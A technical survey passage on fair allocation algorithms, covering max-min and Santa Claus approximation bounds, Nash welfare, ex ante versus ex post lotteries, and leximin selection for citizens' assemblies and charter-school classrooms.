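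The problem is still relatively easy with two identical agents. With 100 items, each worth a whole number up to 1,000, there are about 10³⁰ allocations, but agent 1's utility can take at most 100,001 different values. A program can go through the items one at a time and record which values are possible so far. If the numbers are large, rounding them first keeps the list short but introduces a small error. Chakrabarty, Chuzhoy and Khanna, in *On Allocating Goods to Maximize Fairness*, credit Gerhard Woeginger with an *approximation scheme* for any fixed number of agents, even if they value the items differently. An approximation scheme gets as close to the optimum as the designer likes in polynomial time. Woeginger gave another scheme for any number of identical agents.

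### One item each

Max-min is also easy to solve when each agent gets exactly one item, as when a firm gives each employee an office. Suppose agent 1 values two offices at 10 and 4, and agent 2 values them at 5 and 1. Giving agent 1 the better office produces the higher sum, 11 against 9, but giving it to agent 2 produces the higher minimum, 4 against 1.

Maximising the sum in this setting is the classic assignment problem, which has fast exact algorithms. The max-min version is the *bottleneck* assignment problem. Among the methods that *Bottleneck flows in networks* (2007) reviews is one based on thresholds, which works as follows for utilities:

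1. Choose a threshold, t, and ignore every agent–item pair worth less than t.
2. Check whether the remaining pairs allow every agent to have a different item.
3. Raise t if they do and lower it if they don't.

In the office example, a threshold of 4 rules out only the pair worth 1 and leaves a complete assignment. At a threshold of 5, both agents need the better office, so no complete assignment is possible. With n agents and n items, there are at most n² thresholds to try, and a binary search tests only a few of them.

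The problem becomes hard again when each agent must get exactly k items, for any k from 2 upwards. Ferraioli, Gourvès and Monnot (2014) proved in *On Regular and Approximately Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* that this version of max-min is strongly NP-complete, which means that it stays hard even when all the values are small numbers. Recording the possible totals therefore doesn't help.

They also showed that thresholds still guarantee 1/k of the best minimum. If every agent can get a utility of u from k items, every agent can get at least one item worth at least u/k. Their algorithm finds the highest threshold at which every agent can get k items, including one worth at least the threshold. One of their applications is a conference committee that gives each reviewer the same number of papers. With two papers each, the worst-off reviewer gets at least half of the best possible minimum,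 but with ten the guarantee is only a tenth.

### How close a fast algorithm can get

An algorithm for max-min has an *approximation factor* of 2 if the minimum it reaches is always at least half of the best possible minimum. In 2005 Ivona Bezáková and Varsha Dani proved that no polynomial-time algorithm has a factor below 2 unless P = NP. Their proof starts from a three-way matching problem, according to Ferraioli and colleagues.

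A festival has equal numbers of drivers, cooks and guides, and a list of trios, each with one driver, one cook and one guide, who would work together. Deciding whether some of these trios can include everyone exactly once is NP-complete. This becomes an allocation problem if each trio is treated as an agent. Each cook and each guide is an item worth 1 to the trios that include that person. For each driver who appears in k trios, there are also k − 1 vouchers, each worth 2 to any of those trios.

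At least one trio per driver gets no voucher, so it can reach a utility of 2 only by getting both its cook and its guide. A minimum of 2 is therefore possible exactly when the selection exists, and otherwise the best minimum is at most 1. An algorithm with a factor below 2 would have to return 2 whenever 2 is possible, so it would solve the matching problem.

The table gives the best factors known in late 2026 for additive utilities, with n agents and m items. The limits hold if P ≠ NP.

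| Problem | Best factor of a fast algorithm | No fast algorithm can get below |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min, one item each | 1 (exact) | – |
| Max-min, every value 0 or 1 | 1 (exact) | – |
| Max-min, identical agents | any factor above 1 | not solvable exactly |
| Max-min, each item wanted by at most two agents | 2 | 2 |
| Max-min, each item has one value for all who want it | just above 4 | 2 |
| Max-min, any values | of order √n, or m^ε for any fixed ε > 0 | 2 |
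| Nash welfare, any values | about 1.45 | about 1.076 |

### The configuration linear programme

Many of these algorithms begin by solving a linear programme that allows some kind of splitting. The optimal value is an upper bound on the best minimum, and the algorithm then tries to turn the solution into an allocation of whole items. The simplest programme lets agents take fractions of items, as with machine time, but its bound can be far too high. Suppose three agents each value each of two large items at 6, and each also has a small item worth 2 that nobody else wants. If items can be split, each agent can take two-thirds of a large item and its own small one, for a utility of 6. If they can't, at least one agent gets no large item, so the best minimum is 2.

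In 2006 Nikhil Bansal and Maxim Sviridenko introduced the *configuration linear programme*, which lets agents take fractions of whole bundles. It works like this:

1. Choose a target utility, t.
2. For each agent, list every bundle worth at least t to that agent. These bundles are its configurations.
3. Give each agent a share of each bundle on its list, with shares that are not negative and add up to 1.
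4. For each item, add up the shares of all the bundles that contain it, across all agents. This total can't exceed 1.
5. If some set of shares meets these conditions, raise t. Otherwise lower it.

If the target in the example is 6, every bundle on the lists must contain a large item, because the small items are worth only 2 in total. The three agents' shares would then need at least three large items, but there are only two. The same is true of any target above 2, so the programme's bound is 2, which is the correct answer.

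The highest target that passes, T*, is at least as high as the best minimum that a real allocation can achieve, because any real allocation is also a solution to the programme, with a share of 1 for each agent's bundle.

The lists can be enormous, since m items form 2^m bundles, but instead of writing them out, a solver can look for item prices that prove a target impossible. A target is impossible exactly when, at some item prices, the agents' cheapest adequate bundles cost more in total than all the items together. In the example, if each large item costs 1 and each small item costs nothing, three adequate bundles cost 3, while all the items together cost 2. *Submodular Max-Min Allocation under Identical Valuations* (Boehmer, 2026) notes that finding an agent's cheapest adequate bundle is the knapsack problem. Fast algorithms approximate the knapsack problem well, so a solver can find T*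 to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

Even this bound can be too high. Four agents want the items in the table. A large item is worth 2, and a small item 1, to each agent who wants it.

| Agent | Large item | Small items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | a, b |
| 2 | P | c, d |
| 3 | Q | a, c |
| 4 | Q | b, d |

A target of 2 is feasible for the programme. Each agent takes half of its large item and half of each of its two small items, which uses up every item exactly. When items can't be split, either agent 1 or agent 2 goes without P, and either agent 3 or agent 4 goes without Q. To reach 2, the two agents without a large item would each need both of their small items, but their pairs always have an item in common. The best minimum is therefore 1, half of the programme's bound.

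The *integrality gap* of a linear programme is the largest possible ratio between its bound and the true optimum. A proof that compares an algorithm's result only with this bound can't establish an approximation factor smaller than the gap.

### The Santa Claus problem

In the last two examples, each item has the same value for every agent who wants it. Many researchers call this case the *Santa Claus problem*, because Santa's gifts have fixed values but each child wants only some of them. (Others use the name for max-min allocation with any values.) The 2005 limit applies even to this case, because the festival items also have one value each.

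Feige's *On Allocations that Maximize Fairness* first proved that the integrality gap here is bounded by a constant, however many agents there are. *Improved Integrality Gap in Max-Min Allocation* (Haxell and Szabó, 2022) later lowered the bound to 3.534 with a new method based on topology. *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus* (Boehmer and Huang, 2026) simplified that method and lowered the bound to 3.4. The four-agent example shows that the gap is at least 2, so its true value is between 2 and 3.4.

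Boehmer and Huang consider all the bundles that would give an agent at least T*/3.4 and connect two bundles of different agents if they share an item. They then use a topological condition to prove that it's possible to pick one bundle for each agent so that no two of them share an item. If T* is 34, a designer learns from this proof that the best minimum is between 10 and 34, but the proof doesn't provide a fast way to find the bundles.

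The best known factor for finding an allocation in polynomial time is just above 4. *A Tale of Santa Claus, Hypergraphs and Matroids* (Davies, Rothvoss and Zhang, 2018) and *Restricted Max-Min Allocation* (Cheng and Mao, 2019) both achieve it. Algorithms of this type usually separate large gifts from small ones. With a factor of 4, one gift worth a quarter of the target is enough for a child, as *Distributed Santa Claus via Global Rounding* (2026) explains, so the difficult part is combining small gifts for the remaining children. The algorithm satisfies the children one at a time. If a new child's bundle would take gifts from other children, the algorithm looks for replacements for those children, and then for any others the replacements would affect, until it finds a chain of exchanges that works.

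Cheng and Mao's factor is 4 + δ for any positive δ, but the running time includes the number of agents raised to a power that grows as δ shrinks. These factors are worst-case guarantees, which show that the problem is far more manageable than max-min with arbitrary values but don't measure how well an algorithm will do on a typical list of gifts.

### When agents value the same item differently

With arbitrary values, the integrality gap of the configuration programme grows as √n. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, gave an algorithm that matches this gap up to a constant factor. It solves the programme, uses the shares in the solution as probabilities to match some agents with one large item each, and then gives bundles of smaller items to the others. The guarantees of earlier versions were worse by a factor that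 grew with log n. Because of the gap, no algorithm whose guarantee is measured against this programme alone can improve on the new one by more than a constant factor.

Chakrabarty and colleagues had already avoided the gap with an algorithm that solves a linear programme, uses the result to build an easier version of the problem, and repeats. It achieves a factor of about m^ε, ignoring logarithmic terms, for any positive ε. The running time is m raised to a power proportional to 1/ε. With 1,000 items and ε = 0.1, m^ε is only about 2, but even if the power were exactly 1/ε, the algorithm would need 10³⁰ steps.

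Chen and colleagues compare the two guarantees. The m^ε factor is better when the number of items is at most a polynomial in the number of agents and ε is small enough. Among polynomial-time algorithms, their own guarantee is better when the number of items grows faster than any polynomial in the number of agents. Both guarantees are weak for a problem with 100 agents, where √n is 10 before counting the constant.

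The gap between a limit of 2 and factors that grow with the size of the problem is very wide, and nobody has raised the limit since 2005. *Scheduling Problems with Constrained Rejections* (Davies, Guruswami and Ren, 2025) explains why the earlier hardness constructions can't prove a limit above 2. They can all be rewritten so that at most two agents want each item, and Chakrabarty and colleagues have a factor-2 algorithm for exactly that case.

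The same article discusses whether the problem gets easier if the designer can leave some agents without a guarantee. Suppose some allocation would give everyone at least T. An algorithm that Daniel Golovin published in 2005 finds an allocation that gives at least T/k to a fraction 1 − 1/k of the agents, for any whole number k. With k = 2, half of the agents get at least half of T, and with k = 10, 90% get at least a tenth of T.

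Davies, Guruswami and Ren proved that, for some positive constants δ and ε, no fast algorithm can always find an allocation that gives a fraction 1 − δ of the agents at least (1 − ε)T, unless P = NP. Max-min therefore stays hard even if a designer is willing to ignore a few of the agents. But δ and ε may be tiny, so a fast algorithm that gives 90% of agents half of T could still exist.

### Cases with exact solutions

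If every item is worth 0 or 1 to each agent, matching solves the max-min problem exactly. To test a target of t, the designer gives each agent t slots and checks whether every slot can be filled with a different item that the slot's agent wants.

A natural next step is to let each agent value every item at one of two positive numbers, low or high, which are the same for everyone. *Settling the Computational Complexity of Max-Min Allocation with Ternary Valuations* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) resolved the remaining open questions for this case. After any common factor is divided out of the two numbers, a fast exact algorithm exists if the low number is 1 or 2, but even getting arbitrarily close to the optimum is NP-hard if it is 3 or more.

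Instances where the low value is 2 needed a new method. Suppose the values are 2 and 5 and the target is 17. An agent with no high-value items needs nine items. With one high-value item it needs seven in total, with two it needs six and with three it needs four. The three high-value items therefore reduce the number needed by 2, 1 and 2 in turn. An ordinary matching can handle reductions that shrink with each item, but here the third reduction is larger than the second. Vu and colleagues solved this by adding pairs of slots that can be matched with each other as well as with items.

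When items are worth 3 or 4, the problem can encode three-way matching. The only ways to make exactly 12 are three items worth 4 or four items worth 3, so an agent who needs exactly 12 must get all three of its high-value items or none. For these values, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below 12/11, or about 1.09. Vu and colleagues also gave an algorithm that guarantees a factor of at most √(3/2), about 1.22, for any two positive values. It rounds the ratio between the values down and up to the nearest half, solves both versions exactly and keeps the better result. For values of 3 and 4, this guarantees a factor of 9/8.

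These results are useful in practice because people often find it easier to mark items as "fine" or "good" than to give them exact numbers. But letting people reject items too can make the problem hard again. With values of 0, 1 and 2, the factor-2 limit applies in full.

### Nash welfare

Maximising Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, gives a compromise in the three-item example. Agent 1 gets items B and C and agent 2 gets item A, for a product of 13 × 5 = 65. The next best allocations have a product of 56. The total utility of 18 and the minimum of 5 both lie between the values obtained by maximising the sum and by maximising the minimum.

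Maximising the product of the agents' utilities exactly is NP-hard, but fast algorithms get much closer to the optimum than they do for max-min. Researchers usually measure these algorithms by the geometric mean of the utilities, which is the nth root of the product for n agents. According to Chekuri and colleagues, the best known approximation factor for additive utilities is e^(1/e), or about 1.45, however many agents and items there are. Chen and colleagues report essentially the same factor for agents with different weights.

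Viswanathan (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP*, showed that no fast algorithm can have a factor below about 1.076, raising the earlier limit of 1.069. The result originally depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard certain problems are to approximate. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. The limit now depends only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

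A constant-factor approximation of Nash welfare doesn't protect the worst-off agent. With 100 agents, if the geometric mean of their utilities is a factor of 1.45 below the optimum, the product is a factor of about 10¹⁶ below it. All of that loss could fall on one agent while the other 99 get their optimal-allocation utilities. A designer who chooses Nash welfare because it is easier to approximate should still check the lowest utility in the result.

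### Solving a real problem

Despite the worst-case limits, a designer can still solve a particular problem exactly, especially a small one. The usual tool is an *integer linear programme*, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. The designer can adapt the max-min programme for machine time by replacing the shares of the hour with a variable for each agent–item pair. The variable is 1 if the agent gets the item and 0 otherwise, and each item's variables must add up to 1.

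A solver typically begins by allowing items to be divided. If the solution splits an item, the solver separately solves the cases where a particular agent gets that item and where that agent doesn't, dropping any case whose bound is no better than the value of an allocation already found. Dall'Aglio and Mosca (2005) take this approach for two players in *Filling knapsacks with candies*.

In the three-item example, the fractional solution gives agent 1 item C and 3/11 of B, and gives agent 2 item A and the rest of B. Each agent's utility is then 87/11, or about 7.9. Since all the values are whole numbers, no allocation of whole items can have a minimum above 7. The solver can stop as soon as it finds one of the two allocations that reach 7.

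When the problem is too large for this, rounding the fractional solution is a good alternative if no single item matters much. The first stage removes unnecessary sharing. Suppose agents 1 and 2 shared both A and B. Agent 2 could take a small amount d of A from agent 1 and give back 5d/4 of B, which leaves agent 2's utility unchanged. Agent 1 would lose 8d in utility and gain 8.75d. They can repeat the exchange until one of the items is no longer shared. Similar exchanges remove longer cycles of shared items, after which n agents share at most n − 1 items.

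The agents and shared items now form one or more trees. In each tree, the designer puts one agent at the top and gives every shared item to the agent directly above it. Each agent can lose only its part of the one item above it, so it loses at most that item's full value. In the example, only B is shared. Putting agent 2 at the top gives utilities of 6 and 9, while putting agent 1 there gives 13 and 5, so the designer should try both.

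Chekuri and colleagues point out that, under this guarantee, an agent keeps at least 98% of its utility in the fractional solution if no item is worth more than 2% of that utility. But Feige warns that the guarantee is useless when one item can be worth as much as the best minimum, as in the hard cases. With the two large items worth 6 and a best minimum of 2, it ensures only that every agent gets at least 2 − 6 = −4.

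Rounding is easier with costs than with goods, where losing one item can leave an agent with nothing. When the agents are machines and the items are jobs, rounding adds at most one job to each machine. If a schedule finishes by time T, no job in it takes longer than T on its machine, so one extra job can at most double the finishing time. Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos used this idea in 1990 to get a factor of 2 for min-max, and showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 3/2 unless P = NP.

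The designer can compare any allocation's minimum with the linear programme's bound. The rounded allocation's minimum of 6 is 76% of the bound of 7.9, which proves that it is at least 76% of the best possible minimum. (The best possible minimum is 7, so the true figure is 86%.) A low percentage is harder to interpret, because the allocation may be poor or the bound may be too high. In the example with two large items, the optimal allocation reaches only a third of the ordinary bound.

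A quick way to improve the bound is to choose a target and count any item worth more than the target as worth exactly the target. If two agents want one item worth 10, the ordinary bound is 5. With the cap, no positive target is possible, because the item provides enough value for only one of the two agents to reach it. Boehmer notes that the capped bound is at most twice the optimum when the agents are identical, but it can be much too high in the Santa Claus problem. It doesn't help in the example with two large items, where the configuration programme is needed to show that 2 is the best possible. None of these checks can detect mistaken or misreported values.

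## Using lotteries when no fixed outcome is fair

If two agents each value a single indivisible item at 1, the lowest utility is 0 whoever gets it. Tossing a fair coin for the item gives each agent an expected utility of 1/2, but one of them still ends up with nothing. The toss is therefore an improvement if the designer applies max-min to expected utilities before the draw, but not if the designer applies it to the utilities after the draw.

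### The minimum before and after the draw

*Ex ante* max-min scores a lottery by the lowest expected utility of any agent, which is 1/2 for the coin toss. *Ex post* max-min scores it by the average, across possible results, of the lowest utility in each result, which is 0 for the coin toss. No lottery can beat the best fixed allocation ex post, because an average of minimums cannot exceed the largest of them.

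The sum objective gives the same answer either way, which is a total of 1 in this example. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) explains this by the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a total equals the total of the averages. Some fixed outcome therefore always achieves the highest expected total, as Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*. A designer who maximises the sum needs a lottery only to break ties.

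In the earlier three-item example, agent 1 values the items at 8, 7 and 6, and agent 2 values them at 5, 4 and 3. Two fixed allocations reach the highest possible minimum utility of 7, giving (8, 7) and (7, 8).

| Choice | Expected utilities | Lowest expected utility | Expected lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either max-min allocation | 8 and 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fair coin between the two | 7.5, 7.5 | 7.5 | 7 |
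| (13, 5) with probability 3/11, (6, 9) with probability 8/11 | 7.9, 7.9 | 7.9 | 5.7 |

The fair coin evens out the agents' prospects without lowering the utility of whoever ends up worse off. The last lottery is the best possible ex ante, but it lowers the expected minimum from 7 to 5.7. Its value of 7.9 matches the earlier bound for divisible items because, with additive utilities, a 3/11 chance of an item has the same expected value as 3/11 of the item.

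### Diamond's objection

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) used a problem with one indivisible good to challenge Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) gives a medical version. Two patients need the same kidney, would benefit equally and have waited equally long, so it is equally good for either to get it. Harsanyi assumed that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory, which makes a coin toss between two equally good outcomes as good as either one. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance.

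The objection also applies to ex post max-min, which scores the toss and both fixed choices at 0. Bradley and Stefánsson note that no theory can favour the toss if it scores each final outcome without regard to its probability and then combines the scores. Ex ante max-min does favour the toss, but doing so violates the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory, under which mixing two options with the same third option never changes their ranking. According to *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, even very weak requirements of ex ante fairness conflict with this axiom.

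Defenders of Harsanyi reply that only final outcomes matter. With or without a toss, one patient gets the kidney and the other does not, and the loser is no healthier for having had a chance. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, discuss two arguments for this view. The first is that if a toss makes the choice fairer, the planner should ignore the result and toss again, and so would never decide. In the second, Harsanyi himself asks why an official lottery should be fairer than the natural lottery of birth and life history.

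Epstein and Segal answer that a toss changes the patients' claims. The claims were equal before it, but the winner's is stronger afterwards, so there is no reason to toss again. Natural chance can have the same effect, in which case a second lottery would add nothing. They accept, for example, that randomly redistributing people's genes would be no fairer than leaving the genes as they are.

This answer requires the designer to keep to the original plan. In an example from Epstein and Segal, two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and both are worth 3. Tossing a coin for the health and giving each person one unit of money produces expected utilities of 7 each, while promising all the money to the loser would produce only 6.5 each. After the toss, the planned utilities are 12 and 2, and giving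 the loser all the money would change them to 10 and 3. Epstein and Segal's objective, the product of the two utilities, now favours that change, and so does max-min. A program that optimises again after the draw would therefore take the winner's money, which gives both people worse prospects before the toss than the original plan.

The philosopher John Broome suggested including fairness in the description of the outcomes. Missing out on a kidney after a fair toss would then be a different outcome from missing out because an official chose someone else. If the second is worse by 0.2, giving the kidney directly to one patient yields a total of 0.8 and the toss yields 1, so even the sum would favour the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but say it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes. A designer would also have to find a number for the harm of unfair treatment, and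 that number would decide the result.

In the kidney case, a designer can use the lottery without settling the dispute, because the toss is better if Diamond is right and just as good as choosing directly if only final outcomes matter. The two views conflict when a fixed compromise is available, as in the earlier choice between (5, 5) and a toss between (11, 0) and (0, 11). Ex ante max-min selects the toss, which gives each agent an expected 5.5, while ex post max-min selects (5, 5).

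### Computing a fair lottery

A lottery assigns a probability to each allocation, and the agents' expected utilities are linear in those probabilities. The best ex ante lottery is therefore the solution to a linear programme, but one with a variable for every allocation, which is usually far too many to list. *Column generation* adds allocations only as it needs them:

1. Start with a few allocations and solve the linear programme for the lottery over them that has the highest minimum expected utility.
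2. Read off the dual values for the agents. These are the weights that the opponent would choose in the max-min game described for divisible resources.
3. Among all possible allocations, find the one with the largest weighted sum of utilities.
4. If that sum is higher than the current minimum, add the allocation to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The stopping rule is safe because a lottery's lowest expected utility can't exceed its weighted sum, and that sum can't exceed the weighted sum of the best fixed allocation. The table applies the method to the three-item example, starting from the two max-min allocations.

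| Round | Best minimum so far | Weights | Best allocation at these weights | Its weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 1/2, 1/2 | (21, 0) | 10.5 |
| 2 | 7.64 | 4/11, 7/11 | (6, 9) | 7.91 |
| 3 | 7.88 | 3/8, 5/8 | (13, 5) | 8 |
| 4 | 7.91 | 4/11, 7/11 | (13, 5) or (6, 9) | 7.91 |

Step 3 is easy here because each item goes to the agent with the higher weighted value for it. Finding the best fixed allocation for max-min is NP-hard even with additive utilities, so allowing lotteries makes the problem much easier.

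Hartman and colleagues prove a general version of this result for leximin. Given any algorithm that maximises a weighted sum of non-negative utilities, their method finds a lottery whose expected utilities are leximin optimal. The method maximises the lowest expected utility, then the sum of the two lowest, then the sum of the three lowest, and so on, without reducing the earlier sums. If the algorithm only guarantees some fraction of the best weighted sum, the lottery guarantees the same fraction of the leximin optimum. For submodular utilities, the earlier guarantees for the sum therefore also apply to leximin, at 1/2 with a simple method and about 63% with a randomised one.

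A lottery over n + 1 allocations is also enough to give n agents any achievable list of expected utilities, though an algorithm may return more allocations. In one of Hartman and colleagues' applications, an event has limited space and groups of friends want to attend only if the whole group gets in. Maximising the weighted sum is then a knapsack problem, so a designer can approximate the leximin lottery as closely as they like in polynomial time.

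### Selecting citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected people who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers typically invite thousands of people, of whom perhaps 2–5% volunteer, and draw the panel from this pool. Volunteers are not typical of the population, so organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education. The quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance. If a panel of four needs two graduates and two non-graduates, and the pool has eight graduates and two non-graduates, each graduate has a 25% chance and both non-graduates are certain to be selected.

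Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, treated each volunteer's chance of selection as a utility and used column generation to find the leximin lottery over panels that meet the quotas. Finding a valid panel is hard in theory, but an integer linear programme was fast enough in practice. They compared the results with those of Legacy, an algorithm that the Sortition Foundation in the UK had used. Legacy added people one at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later, and did not control anyone's overall chance of selection.

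The table shows four of the ten real pools that Flanigan and colleagues tested. The figures for Legacy are 99% confidence upper bounds, which they estimated from repeated runs.

| Organiser | Pool | Panel | Average chance | Lowest chance, Legacy | Lowest chance, leximin | Time for leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest pool) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% | 67 minutes |
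| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% | 37 seconds |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% | 1 minute |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% | 1 second |

Across the ten pools, the lowest chance of selection under leximin was between 26% and 65% of the average chance. In the median pool, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under Legacy than anyone had under leximin.

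The people Legacy was least likely to select tended to have several characteristics that were common among volunteers. Their greater willingness to volunteer could not make up for their low chances of selection. The lowest chance under Legacy was typically less than a hundredth of the average, so these people would have had to volunteer 100 times as often as average, which is impossible with response rates of 2–5%. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used the leximin algorithm to select more than 40 panels.

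### Misreporting characteristics to join a panel

Volunteers usually report their own characteristics, so they can try to improve their chances of selection by lying. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) attributes leximin's vulnerability to such lying to the fact that it raises low probabilities without limiting high ones. *Minimax* instead makes the highest probability as low as possible, but it often leaves many people with no chance of selection.

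A small made-up pool shows both problems. A panel of two must include exactly one woman and exactly one graduate. The pool has 1 female graduate, 10 female non-graduates, 10 male graduates and 40 male non-graduates. A male non-graduate can serve only with the female graduate. The last column gives the chance that a female non-graduate is selected if she falsely claims to have a degree.

| Rule | Female graduate | Other women and male graduates | Men without a degree | Woman who lies |
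|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 80% | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| Minimax | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.2% on average | 9.1% |
| All valid panels equally likely | 28.6% | 7.1% | 0.7% | 23.5% |

Leximin has to select the female graduate 80% of the time to give each of the 40 men a 2% chance, so anyone who can pass as a second female graduate gains a great deal. Minimax removes the woman's incentive to lie, but it leaves the men without degrees a combined chance of only 9.1%. The rule does not specify how to divide that chance, so one man could get all of it and the other 39 none.

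Researchers have since looked for rules between these extremes. One objective, called Goldilocks, aims to avoid both very low and very high probabilities. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes the lottery with the most randomness, or maximum entropy, which makes all valid panels equally likely. Organisers could get the same result by drawing panels at random until one met the quotas, but this would be far too slow, so the proposed algorithm uses a faster method. In the example, lying raises the woman's chance from 7.1% to 23.5% under this rule, compared with a rise from 2% to 40% under leximin. The gain is still larger than under minimax, and the lowest chance in the pool is only 0.7%, compared with 2% under leximin. Leximin therefore makes most sense when organisers can check the characteristics they use, such as age or place of residence, and is riskier with those they can't, such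 as political opinions.

### Assigning classrooms to charter schools

California law requires school districts to share their facilities fairly with charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. *Leximin Allocations in the Real World* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah, 2018) describes a leximin lottery designed for a large district that asked for help assigning its unused classrooms. Each charter school states how many rooms it needs and which sites it would accept. Its utility is 1 if it gets all its rooms at one acceptable site and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is its chance of getting what it asked for.

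Suppose a site has two free rooms, three schools need one room each and a fourth needs both. Maximising the number of schools served always excludes the fourth school. Leximin gives the fourth school both rooms with probability 2/5 and otherwise selects two of the other three at random, so every school has a 2/5 chance of being served. The expected number of schools served falls from 2 to 1.6.

Truthful reporting is safe under this rule because a lie can't create any useful new outcomes for the school. If it asks for too few rooms or lists a site it can't use, it may win something worthless. If it asks for too many rooms or leaves out a usable site, it becomes harder to place. One might still worry that a school could make itself look badly off to get priority, but Kurokawa and colleagues rule this out with an argument by contradiction:

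- Suppose a lie raises a school's real chance from 40% to 60%. Among all the schools that gain, consider the one with the lowest chance under honest reporting, which is at most 40%.
- Some school with an honest chance no higher than that must have lost. Otherwise the honest lottery would have left room to help a badly off school without hurting anyone equally badly off or worse off, and leximin never does that.
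- Take the loser with the lowest chance after the lie. Going back to the honest lottery would help this school and would not hurt any school at or below its new level. Leximin would therefore not have chosen the lottery that followed the lie.

The same argument shows that no group of schools can lie in a way that benefits all of them. But a school can sometimes help another by lying, without lowering its own chance. In one example with nine schools, the first school asks for three rooms instead of two and keeps its 1/4 chance, while another school's chance rises from 1/2 to 5/8.

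The first step of this reasoning fails for citizens' assemblies. A volunteer who lies about having a degree gets a real seat on a panel that would not have been valid if they had told the truth. To find out whether leximin is safe from lies, a designer should check whether a false report can win an agent something it wants and could not get by telling the truth.

Computing the classroom lottery is NP-hard, but Kurokawa and colleagues solved simulated problems with 300 schools, based on the district's data, in just over three minutes on average. On average, the lottery used fewer than eight allocations, served at least 98% of the largest possible number of schools, and filled at least 98% of the largest possible number of rooms. For the worst case, they proved only that the expected number of rooms filled is at least a quarter of the maximum, and the share of schools served can be arbitrarily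 small.

The district never adopted the system. It collected the schools' preferences in January 2015 but ended the collaboration that April without giving the researchers a reason. The researchers found that the word "lottery" made the method easy to understand but attracted legal objections, even though many charter schools admit their own students by lottery.

### When to accept a lottery

A lottery is easiest to defend when the agents have equal claims and every fixed allocation leaves someone with nothing, and harder to defend when a fixed allocation could give everyone something. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (2021) contrasts tossing a coin for a single item with tossing a coin for two items at once. If the two items are identical and each is worth 1, tossing for both gives each agent an expected utility of 1, the same as giving them one item each. Ex ante max-min therefore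 ranks these options equally, although the toss always leaves one agent with nothing.

Ex ante max-min can favour a lottery even when the loser suffers severe harm. Suppose two patients need the same medicine and there is only one full dose. A full dose cures a patient (utility 10), half a dose keeps a patient alive but ill (utility 4), and a patient with no medicine dies (utility 0). Tossing a coin for the full dose gives each patient an expected utility of 5, so ex ante max-min selects the toss over dividing the dose. If the utilities reflect the patients' own attitudes to risk, both would prefer the toss, which is a serious argument for allowing it. But the designer knows that one patient will die if the coin is tossed and that nothing can make up for it later. Unless the patients have knowingly agreed to the gamble, the designer should compare realised outcomes and divide the dose.

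Irreversible harm does not rule out a lottery when the harm is unavoidable, as when several patients need the same kidney. Epstein and Segal describe the trial of Holmes, a sailor who helped force passengers out of an overloaded boat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly to guard against "partiality and oppression". This reason for a lottery holds even if only final outcomes matter, because a random draw leaves officials less room for favouritism.

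A designer can often make a lottery fair both before and after the draw. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020) construct lotteries in which no agent prefers another's prospects before the draw. After the draw, any envy disappears if one item is removed from the envied agent's bundle. They show that these two guarantees cannot be combined with efficiency unless the designer accepts a slightly weaker guarantee after the draw.

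Another method is to set a floor on realised utility and find the leximin lottery over the allocations that meet it. In the three-item example, a floor of 7 leaves only a fair coin flip between (8, 7) and (7, 8). The floor makes the computation harder because the weighted-sum step must exclude allocations below it. Finding the highest possible floor also means solving the NP-hard problem that using a lottery had avoided.

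The draw should be easy to check. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues converted the leximin lottery into a numbered list of 1,000 panels with almost no loss of fairness. Lottery machines then drew three digits during a live broadcast, and volunteers could look up how many of the panels included them. An early draw is usually better, because waiting for the result can harm people. Epstein and Segal give the example of a military draft, where people have to plan their lives before they know the result. Expected utilities leave out this harm unless the designer includes it.

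## Routing, task assignment and learned policies

Two robots stand on a line at positions 0 and 10, and between them they must visit sites at 2, 4 and 6. The total distance is smallest, at 6, when the first robot visits all three sites and the second stays put. If the first robot visits 2 and 4 and the second visits 6, each travels 4, so the longest route falls from 6 to 4 but the total rises to 8.

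### Total distance or the longest route

If the robots start together and move at the same speed, the longest route determines when the job is finished. Its length is therefore the right measure for a search with a deadline, or for delivery vans that must all finish before a shift ends. The total length of all routes is the right measure when an extra metre costs the same whichever vehicle travels it, as with fuel.

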